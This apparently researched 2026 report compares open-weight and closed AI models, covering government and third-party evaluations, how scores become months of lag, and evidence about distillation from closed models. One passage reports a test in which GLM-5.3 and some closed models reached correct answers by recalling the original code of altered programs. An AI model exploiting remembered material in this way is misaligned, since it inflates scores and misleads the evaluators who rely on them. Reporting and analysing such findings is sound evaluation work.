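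Outside tests support the claim that GLM-5.3 improved on its predecessor, but not the claim that it matches closed models. On 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but here they are only relaying CAISI's verdict. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that the model's cyber ability was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity benchmarks, but trails the closed frontier by six to seven months.

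The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 on 13 long scenarios of its own, and the model completed three of them at least once. This was the firm's best result for an open-weight model, but it was behind those of the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Counting a scenario as completed after a single success is a generous way to score, closer to pass@k than to pass@1.

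A separate test by Irregular weakens the case for relying on unpublished tasks. The firm planted new faults in existing open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Irregular's finding that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined. The model knew the original program and could compare it with the altered one. In some runs this gave the model an early clue, and in others it only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular had seen closed models do the same.

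An unpublished task can still overlap with a model's training data if the tester builds it from public material. PortBench could have this problem if its programs are well known, because the training data might include versions in the target language. CAISI calls the benchmark uncontaminated but has published only a short description of it, so outsiders can't judge how much of its material may have been in the models' training data.

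Kimi K3.1 Pro still had no government evaluation by early December. The latest model assessment in NIST's list of the centre's work is of GLM-5.3. (The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights. A cybersecurity score will therefore be a poor guide to the model's general ability, and an index that includes cybersecurity among its subjects would give the model a lower overall score because of its developer's deliberate choice.

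### Objections to the government tests

The public has to trust whoever runs a private test. Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench for faulty tasks, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults in tasks that human programmers had already screened. Neither of CAISI's reports gives the number of tasks. V4 Pro's standard error of 5.4 points implies at most about 85, if CAISI calculated it in the usual way. Publishing the tasks would let outsiders check them but would also let developers train on them. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a few examples now and the rest once CAISI has replaced them. Anyone can already rerun CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public test on which V4 Pro was further behind GPT-5.5 than on either private test.

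The tasks are also not completely secret. CAISI ran the open-weight models on its own servers but had to send the tasks to the closed models through cloud services. If a task leaked into training data this way, closed models would be more likely to benefit. There is no sign that this has happened, and hidden test cases give some protection.

The complaint about generic agent software has more evidence. In its table for the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, CAISI lists the original DeepSeek-R1 at 25.4% on SWE-bench Verified, where DeepSeek had reported 49.2%. On GPQA Diamond, which needs no agent software, CAISI's figure for R1 was 72.6%, about a point above DeepSeek's. The 24-point gap on SWE-bench is therefore probably due more to the software and token limits than to R1 itself. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers' for these reasons. Giving every model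 the same software is fair in one sense, but it favours models that cope well with unfamiliar software. An open-weight model can perform quite differently with better software. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3, running inside Anthropic's Claude Code, ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an outside test of difficult programming projects.

Token limits seem to matter less, at least in cybersecurity. When AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. CAISI's limits are tighter, and it has not published a similar check for PortBench.

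CAISI, which does the testing, has a reason to find American models ahead. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and its duties include assessing "the state of international AI competition", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. It also works closely with American developers, who gave it versions of their models with the outer safeguards switched off. CAISI presented its first DeepSeek evaluation, in 2025, as a finding of "shortcomings and risks", including risks to national security.

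The reports are less one-sided than that suggests. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on most tests, and it published exam results on which GLM-5.2 beats Opus 4.8. The UK institute, using its own tasks, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, as CAISI did. Britain is an American ally, so this isn't fully independent confirmation, but an invented gap would be unlikely to come out the same in two separate sets of tasks. CAISI's presentation is more suspect than its measurements. It fixed its test suite in advance, but not the selection of tests for the chart that contrasts DeepSeek's benchmarks with CAISI's. That chart includes only the CAISI tests on which V4 Pro lags.

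The strongest objection is that the overall result depends heavily on a few tests. CAISI gives each of its five subjects equal weight and divides that weight equally among the benchmarks within a subject. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, so it counts for a fifth of the total, three times as much as any one mathematics contest. CAISI calculates its overall score with a statistical model, but on an average with the same weights, GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 20 points. ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench together account for 10 of those points, CTF-Archive-Diamond for almost 8, and the other six benchmarks combined for about 2.

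The two private tests account for only part of GPT-5.5's lead. Without them, it would still lead by about 13 points, roughly three-quarters of which comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond. Without that test as well, the lead would fall to about five points. Kimi K2 Thinking showed a similar pattern in late 2025, when CAISI used only published tests. It beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93.1% to 91.8%, and came within about three points on GPQA Diamond, but scored 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

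How far V4 Pro lagged therefore depends on how much weight long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles should get relative to exams. CAISI's equal weighting is one defensible choice. The July report on GLM-5.2 changed the weights by dropping ARC-AGI-2, so GLM-5.2's six-month lag and V4 Pro's eight-month lag come from different mixtures of tests.

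## Turning scores into months behind

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading closed models, but none of the nine tests it used measured time. Converting test scores to months takes two steps. The tester combines each model's results into one number, then finds the date by which closed models had reached the open-weight model's number. Both steps involve choices, and estimates for the open-weight models of 2026 range from about six weeks to ten months.

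### From answers to one ability score

CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as a question. In the simplest version, the chance p that a model solves a task depends only on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

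This is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task.

CAISI starts from a table of which models solved which tasks, and software searches for the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit it. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty. The main advantage is that the models don't all have to take the same tests, because the formula allows for some tests being harder. CAISI could therefore compare 35 models across 16 benchmarks. Among models that took the same tasks, the ranking follows their weighted totals of correct answers.

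CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and V4 Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance.

| Model | Points | Chance on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time |
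|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 43% |

The 93% applies to a single task of that difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored less than 80% on the two benchmarks where V4 Pro scored a little under half. One reason is that benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks that V4 Pro solves 99%, 50% and 1% of the time, for a score of 50%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve 99.9%, 93% and 12% of them, and would score only 69%.

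The formula also gives each model a single ability score, so it predicts that GPT-5.5 has the same advantage on a chemistry question as on a hacking task. V4 Pro's results don't fit that very well, since it came much closer to the leaders in science than in cybersecurity. The 460 points are an average over five equally weighted subjects, and CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro (±28 points) doesn't account for the choice of weights.

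### Two ways to build an index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, is a scale built from many benchmarks. It uses a related formula but treats a whole benchmark as the question. As scaling01 explains, Epoch estimates two numbers for each benchmark. One is its difficulty D, the ability a model needs to score 50%. The other is its slope a, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. A model with ability C should then score

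1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 150, but one has a slope of 0.05 and the other 0.2. A model with an ability of 158 would score 60% on the first and 83% on the second. The steeper benchmark better separates models of similar strength, and the fitting takes this into account. But because slopes differ, an ECI point, unlike a CAISI point, doesn't multiply the odds by a fixed amount. An ECI gap is easier to judge by comparing it with known models. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, GPT-5 has 150 points and GPT-5.5 has 158.

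The same data are also relevant to the original claim about o1. In these data, o1 scores 142.8 points and the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 scores 142.2, a difference much smaller than the margin of error on either score.

Artificial Analysis builds its index more simply, by averaging scores from tests it chooses, with weights it also chooses. scaling01 objects that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight, and that the average ignores how difficult each test is, but still considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness, which may be what a buyer wants to know. The newsletter Interconnects AI complains that the index compresses too many error bars and weaknesses into one score, though that applies to any single number, including Epoch's.

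ECI depends less on hand-picked weights, but someone still has to choose its benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. When Epoch used only software-engineering tests, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. An index with more programming benchmarks would probably have ranked a different model first.

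Scores can also change after publication. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1 had 166 points by October. Artificial Analysis changes its tests between versions of its main index, so Raschka used the firm's separate Progress Index to compare models from different years.

### Looking back and looking forward

Lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching the same level. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle et al., 2026), a study posted on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with o1-preview and R1. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, passed certain scores on several benchmarks. DeepSeek released R1 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025, and it passed some of the same scores.

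The backward-looking lag is how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight model. For those scores, it was 4.3 months on the day R1 came out. The forward-looking lag is how long open-weight models will take to reach the level of today's best closed model. It was also 4.3 months on the day o1-preview came out, but nobody could know that until R1 came out in January.

Raschka's figure for R1 is 130 days, and counting back that far from its release gives the same day in September. DeepSeek's table compared R1 with the December version of o1. The two claims are compatible because DeepSeek claimed parity mainly in mathematics, while Raschka used a broader index.

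Only the backward-looking lag can be measured today, because no public open-weight model yet matches today's best closed model. Averaging the forward-looking lags of older closed models doesn't solve this, because the average leaves out closed models that haven't been matched yet, and their lags may turn out to be the longest.

Estimates of the forward-looking lag are therefore forecasts. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models' ECI scores and projected that they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. The backward-looking lag at the time was about five months. The Chinese trend is projected never to catch up with the American one on ECI, but to overtake it in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index.

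Extrapolating the lag between open and closed models can give a badly wrong date. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a trend to the lag on an Artificial Analysis benchmark and found that it reached zero around that date. Doubleword didn't take the result very seriously and repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks. On 3 December, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind.

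### What a number of days leaves out

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. A backward-looking lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December and 177 days behind two days later.

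The lag also doesn't measure how far ahead the closed models are now. K3.1 Pro has 337 points on the Progress Index, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached by the start of September. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has 368. If Fable 5.2 had scored 340 or 400, K3.1 Pro would still have been 93 days behind.

Whether a gap is measured in points or months matters when progress is uneven. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on ECI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), eight points above Fable 5.1's score in October. The best open and closed models were also eight points apart on average in the first five months of 2026, so one closed release added about as much as the whole earlier gap. A user choosing between two models on a given day probably needs to know the difference in ability more than the number of months.

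### Kimi K3 on two indices

scaling01 calculated the lag of the earlier Kimi K3 on both indices, counting from Moonshot's announcement on 16 July 2026. The first method finds the closed models just below and just above K3. The second fits smooth trends to the best American and Chinese models and measures the time between them.

| | Artificial Analysis index | ECI (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|
| Lag behind the closed models nearest K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
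| Central estimate | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Distance between the trends | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which were released 49 and 37 days before it. On ECI, it scored between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which were released in February and March.

scaling01 calculated the ECI score because Epoch had not yet published one. scaling01 first predicted it from K3's Artificial Analysis score, using the relationship between the two indices for other models, and got 158.3 points. A direct calculation from about nine benchmarks then gave 155.5. K3 therefore did somewhat worse on those benchmarks than its Artificial Analysis score suggested, although the margins of error overlap. Some of the results came from Moonshot, which would be more likely to raise K3's score than to lower it.

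The estimates most likely differ because they use different tests. The Artificial Analysis index gives most of its weight to coding and agent tasks, where K3 was strong, while the ECI calculation included FrontierMath, where K3 was weak. scaling01 prefers the five-month figure as a measure of general ability, which is reasonable, but the shorter figure is more useful to a company that wants a model for routine coding.

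Raschka's figure for K3 lies between them, at 95 days. It starts from the release of the weights, 11 days after the announcement, and uses the Progress Index.

### Epoch's three months and four

Epoch AI first estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a good deal, and at one point it disappeared. On Epoch's index, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI reopened the gap with o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models.

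In May 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) put the average lag since January at four months. The increase is weak evidence that the lag had grown, because four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval and Epoch had changed its method. For the first estimate, Epoch averaged the time between open and closed models over levels of ability. For the second, it took the best open-weight model available on each day of the period and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

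Counting an open-weight model as caught up once the closed one is "not significantly better" makes the lag considerably shorter. Edwards and Emberson refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the refits. When they instead required it to score higher than the closed one, the average lag rose from four months to six.

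For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 points when Moonshot released it in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so K2.6 was at least five months behind under the strict rule. Under the lenient rule, the two-point difference may be noise, in which case the count starts only when a clearly better closed model appears. The lenient rule avoids treating tiny differences as real, but it favours models with few test results, because their scores are more uncertain.

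Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity, which Barry reported for GLM-5.3, dates from 16 October 2026 and uses a version of ECI built from cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, where the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. Both lags are longer than the general ones, though each covers a single skill.

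### Public tests and private tests

Ihle and colleagues analyzed 17 benchmarks separately instead of combining them into one ability score. In May 2026 they found that open-weight models were then four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions are not publicly available.

On most benchmarks, the thresholds are five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model passing it. If the same two models are the first to pass several thresholds on a benchmark, the pair counts once. This gave about 110 measurements from nine public benchmarks and eight private ones.

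The figures are averages of the gaps that a new open-weight model closes, and these gaps can be longer than the model's own lag. Suppose closed models passed 20%, 30% and 40% on a test ten, seven and four months ago, and a new open-weight model jumps from below 20% to 41%. The gaps it closes average seven months, although closed models passed 40% only four months earlier. Something like this happened with Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2. One measurement for that model was ten months, but the study's reply to a commenter acknowledged that K2.5 itself was not as far behind. This averaging probably explains some of the difference between the study's figures and Epoch's, but not the difference between public and private tests, because the study measured both in the same way.

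The authors attribute that difference to open-weight developers failing to remove all benchmark questions from their training data, training their models specifically for public tests, or both. They also suspect, though they call this speculation, that the lag in real work is even longer, because even private tests tend to resemble the tasks that developers train on. Epoch now lists the weaker results on private tests as one reason its own four-month estimate may be too short.

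Some of the difference may have other causes:

- **Hosting.** At least three of the private tests, including FrontierMath, reach open-weight models through outside hosts, whose faults can lower the scores.
- **Access.** OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The two ARC-AGI tests pass their questions to closed developers' own services. If either helped closed models, it would lengthen the measured lag.
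- **Self-reported scores.** Several public benchmarks rely on scores from developers or other contributors. On Humanity's Last Exam, every open-weight score that set a lag was self-reported.
- **Missing models.** Few benchmarks test every important model promptly. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which measurements to keep, and the authors overruled it only to accept more.

The private tests also cover different subjects. They include all three tests that the authors class as reasoning, while the public ones include many exams. Comparing the two groups therefore can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effects of subject and difficulty. A better experiment would compare published and unpublished questions from the same test. Still, WeirdML and SimpleBench, two of the private benchmarks that the authors consider cleanest, avoid the problems of OpenAI's access and ARC's exposure. Interconnects AI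 also names WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 as tests where open-weight models are far behind, but says these models do unexpectedly well on many others.

### Why the estimates differ

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a web page that tracks 324 open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, put the best of them an estimated 3.4 months behind closed models in June.

| Estimate | Measure | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
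|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI | best since 2023 | 3.5 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | its own set of tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| Ihle and colleagues, May 2026 | public tests | first past each threshold | 4–6 |
| Ihle and colleagues, May 2026 | private tests | first past each threshold | 8–10 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | ECI | best on each day of 2026 | 4, or 6 under the strict rule |
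| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.5 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | ECI | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |
| Barry, October 2026 | cybersecurity ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 at release, 3.1 on 3 December |

The choice of tests seems to matter most. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind on CAISI's tests, but *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it 2.2 months behind at release, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is the shortest lag listed on the page. The estimates also differ on the trend. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and later fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. Ihle and colleagues found that the lag was shortest around R1's release, a month after V3's,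 and had grown since.

The choice of release date makes a smaller difference. The months can be counted up to the open model's announcement, the release of its weights, or the day of writing. Closed models are also often released weeks apart, so a difference of a point or two in the open model's score can change which closed model it matches and move the matching date by a month or more.

The estimated lag also depends on which models are counted. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, twice its first figure for open-weight models. The best open-weight models of 2023 and early 2024 included American ones such as Llama, which shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one. Most estimates count closed models only from their public release. By scaling01's estimate, Mythos Preview had 161 ECI points in April 2026, when only selected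 organisations could use it, and the publicly available Fable 5 had 160 in June. Counting Mythos Preview would put an open-weight model that reached 160 two months further behind.

These estimates are not all independent. Ihle and colleagues took almost all their data from Epoch's collection of benchmark results, so their figure for public tests is unsurprisingly close to Epoch's. Only Raschka's estimate covers K3.1 Pro, and it comes from Artificial Analysis, whose main index showed much shorter lags for both V4 Pro and K3 than other measures did. Three months is therefore probably too short for K3.1 Pro on private tests, but nobody has yet published enough of those results to say by how much.

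## Evidence about how a model was trained

A three-month lag looks the same whether Moonshot developed its own methods or trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on a closed model's answers. The difference matters for forecasts because a developer that depends on another model's answers may have to wait for that model to improve.

Downloading a model's weights doesn't settle how it was trained. Training adjusts each parameter many times by small amounts, and the final weights preserve only the sum of those changes. Investigators can test whether a model gives higher probabilities to particular text, as it tends to do with text that resembles its training data. Otherwise they depend on what the developer discloses, on outsiders who repeat the training, or on the records of the company whose model the developer may have used.

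### DeepSeek's account of R1

DeepSeek has published the fullest account from a developer of how a model was trained. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described R1 in a peer-reviewed paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* that September. *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's longer version, explains the training in detail.

DeepSeek started from its own pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. To make the experimental R1-Zero, it used reinforcement learning alone. At each step the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, and a program scored the attempts. The algorithm then compared each attempt with the others at the same question:

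advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn one point each, while the rest earn zero. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps.

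R1 was trained in more stages. DeepSeek collected correct solutions from R1-Zero, had human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more readable style, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on a few thousand of them. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used this model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions. It added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, fine-tuned another fresh copy of the base model on the whole set, and finished with more reinforcement learning. R1 is therefore partly a distilled model itself, trained on its predecessor's outputs.

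| Model | Training on top of the base model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces (rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 50.0% | 1444 |
| First intermediate model | a few thousand rewritten solutions | 59.0% | 57.5% | 1534 |
| Second intermediate model | as above, then reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 63.5% | 1687 |
| Third intermediate model | 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 64.6% | 1746 |
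| R1 | as above, then reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 65.9% | 2029 |

These scores are evidence about whether DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's outputs, as some suspect. R1-Zero scored within two points of R1 on AIME. If it was trained without any worked examples, as DeepSeek says, copied solutions can hardly explain R1's mathematical ability. The case is less clear for programming, where R1-Zero scored 50.0% on LiveCodeBench and the model trained on 800,000 examples scored 64.6%. DeepSeek says its own models wrote the solutions among those examples, but outsiders can't check this without the data.

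DeepSeek estimated that all this cost $294,000. It used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and 80 hours to train R1, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare the examples. It assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The figure leaves out the base model, which cost about another $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The reasoning stages were therefore about a twentieth of the total. DeepSeek's cost table also doesn't list its preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

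DeepSeek also reported that it tried rewarding individual steps of a solution and using a tree search over possible solutions, but neither worked well enough at scale. ARC Prize had guessed that OpenAI's o3 relied on a search of this kind. If o1 did too, DeepSeek matched o1's mathematics scores with a different method, which would be an achievement but not a replication of OpenAI's work.

The main omission is the training data. DeepSeek gave the number of problems in each subject (26,000 in mathematics, for example) and described how it filtered them, but did not publish the problems themselves. Other developers can imitate the method, but they can't confirm that DeepSeek followed it.

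### What the referees could settle

In January 2025, news reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. When the Nature referees raised this, DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

That denial covers the reasoning examples, but not the base model or the 200,000 other examples, some of which DeepSeek reused from the fine-tuning data of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek wrote that it pre-trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally add OpenAI-generated text in the final phase of pre-training.

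DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the knowledge cut-off for V3-Base, and OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. If the cut-off is right, any text generated by OpenAI models in the pre-training data came from models earlier than o1.

The base model still matters, because reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to reward. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the paper, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*) that without any, there is "no learning signal whatsoever". V3-Base was already good enough to produce correct attempts, perhaps partly because it had been trained on outputs from other companies' models. DeepSeek's experiment with a Qwen model released before o1 partly addresses this possibility. Reinforcement learning improved that model too, though to a much lower level than R1's.

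Another referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 had persuaded him that DeepSeek's training method probably worked well enough without them. Those attempts are good evidence that DeepSeek didn't need to copy o1, but weaker evidence that it didn't copy it, because a company may take a shortcut it doesn't need.

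### Recipes that others can check

Outsiders can check how a fully open model was trained without relying on the developer's word. Ai2 publishes the data and code behind Olmo 3, so a sceptic can search the data for text from a closed model, remove it, and train the model again. Retraining is expensive, but somebody with enough computing power could do it. Mozilla found no training recipe that open among the notable releases it examined, so models such as Kimi K3 can't be checked this way.

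Results from Open R1 and OpenThoughts, whose training examples are public, confirm one part of DeepSeek's account: distillation from a strong reasoning model works about as well as DeepSeek reported.

However, both projects used teacher models whose training data are not public, so inspecting every example in the projects' datasets would not reveal where the teachers' abilities came from.

Developers can also catch up by using open research, without copying a model or inventing everything themselves. Nathan Lambert, a former Ai2 researcher who writes Interconnects, traces one part of Kimi K3's design to a family of methods that academics did much to develop. Researchers introduced a closely related method, Gated Delta Networks, in late 2024. Ai2 used it in Olmo Hybrid, and Alibaba moved its Qwen models to a related design. By mid-2026, frontier models were using such methods.

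### What service records show

A company that sells access to a closed model can see who uses it and for what. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the requests concerned | Evidence for naming the developer |
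|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewording replies on politically sensitive topics | request data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | request data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use | request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's product plans |

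Anthropic said it was highly confident in all three attributions. It caught MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, and reported that nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic published a summary but not the logs, so outsiders can't check the attributions. In a memo the same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling American models, according to a Reuters report cited in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

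If Anthropic's records are accurate, they show that a developer had access to Claude, how much it used Claude and on what subjects, but not what it did with the answers. The developer may have copied them into a training set, but Anthropic lists other possible uses. DeepSeek's requests included asking Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, and those grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A developer might also have Claude write new tasks for another model to practise on. In both cases, the open-weight model could benefit from Claude without imitating Claude's text.

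The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their effect. s1 improved greatly with only 1,000 examples, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have mattered even though they are fewer than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to fine-tune R1. MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, yet when Interconnects ranked eight leading developers in July 2026, Moonshot was third and MiniMax did not appear. Either the two developers used the answers very differently, or other parts of their training mattered more.

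Anthropic's records don't support its statement that these laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. To support it, Anthropic would have to know how good the models would have been without those capabilities. Anthropic also has an interest in the claim, because the three companies are its competitors and it argues in the same post that people wrongly take their progress as a sign that American export controls on chips are failing.

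Much of the public reaction accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries to train Claude. That may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but not whether its records are accurate. A lawsuit against the three companies could have tested the evidence, but Anthropic had not announced one at the time.

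DeepSeek's statement to the Nature referees was about R1 and OpenAI's models, and Nature published the paper five months before Anthropic's post, so the statement does not answer Anthropic's accusation. Anthropic does not say which DeepSeek or Kimi models benefited from the exchanges.

### Looking for a teacher in the weights

Anyone can test an open-weight model for signs that it was distilled from another model, without access to a company's records. The simplest sign is that the model calls itself ChatGPT or Claude, but this is almost useless as evidence. The web is full of chatbot transcripts, and a model trained on them can pick up the wrong name even if its developer never used the other company's service.

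Rawat and colleagues developed a more careful method. It compares the suspect with an earlier model from the same family, called the reference, and works as follows:

1. Put about 200 public problems to each candidate teacher and keep the answers.
2. Measure how well the suspect predicts each answer. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −ln p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means a better prediction.
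3. Measure the reference's loss on the same answers and subtract the suspect's. The difference shows how much more predictable the teacher's writing has become since the earlier model.
4. Average the differences for each teacher. The highest average marks the likeliest teacher.
5. Accuse that teacher only if its lead over the runner-up is significantly above a threshold, and only if two separate sets of problems both point to it.

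Suppose the suspect model has a loss of 0.50 on teacher A's answers and 0.40 on teacher B's, while the reference model has losses of 0.90 and 0.45. The improvement over the reference is 0.40 for A and only 0.05 for B, so the comparison favors A even though the suspect's loss is lower on B's answers. B's answers were already easy for the reference model to predict. Rawat and colleagues found that without the reference, plain loss never picked the right teacher when that teacher was gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3-8B.

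They tested the method on 19 small models that they had distilled themselves and on seven published models distilled from R1.

| Task | Their own models | Published models |
|---|---|---|
| Name the teacher from a list that includes it | 19 of 19 | 7 of 7 |
| Say whether the teacher is on the list, with a threshold set on other students of the same teachers | 63 of 76 (83%) | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| The same, with a threshold set on students of different teachers | 46 of 76 (61%) | – |
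| The same, with the threshold from their own models | – | 15 of 28 (54%) |

The method is excellent at picking the real teacher model from a list that includes it, but much worse at the harder task an investigator faces, which is deciding whether the real teacher is on the list at all. Its 54% accuracy on that task is little better than chance, because the real teacher was on the list in half of the cases. When the threshold was set using different teachers and the real teacher was missing from the list, the full test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

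These figures don't include the error rate that would matter most to an accused developer, which is how often the method would identify a teacher for a model trained without one. Every student in the trials had a teacher, and the researchers created the negative cases by leaving that teacher off the list.

Hidden reasoning is an even bigger obstacle. When Rawat and colleagues gave the method R1's final answers without its reasoning traces, it failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the published models. OpenAI hides o1's traces and Anthropic shows only summaries for its Fable models, so the method is weakest in the most disputed cases.

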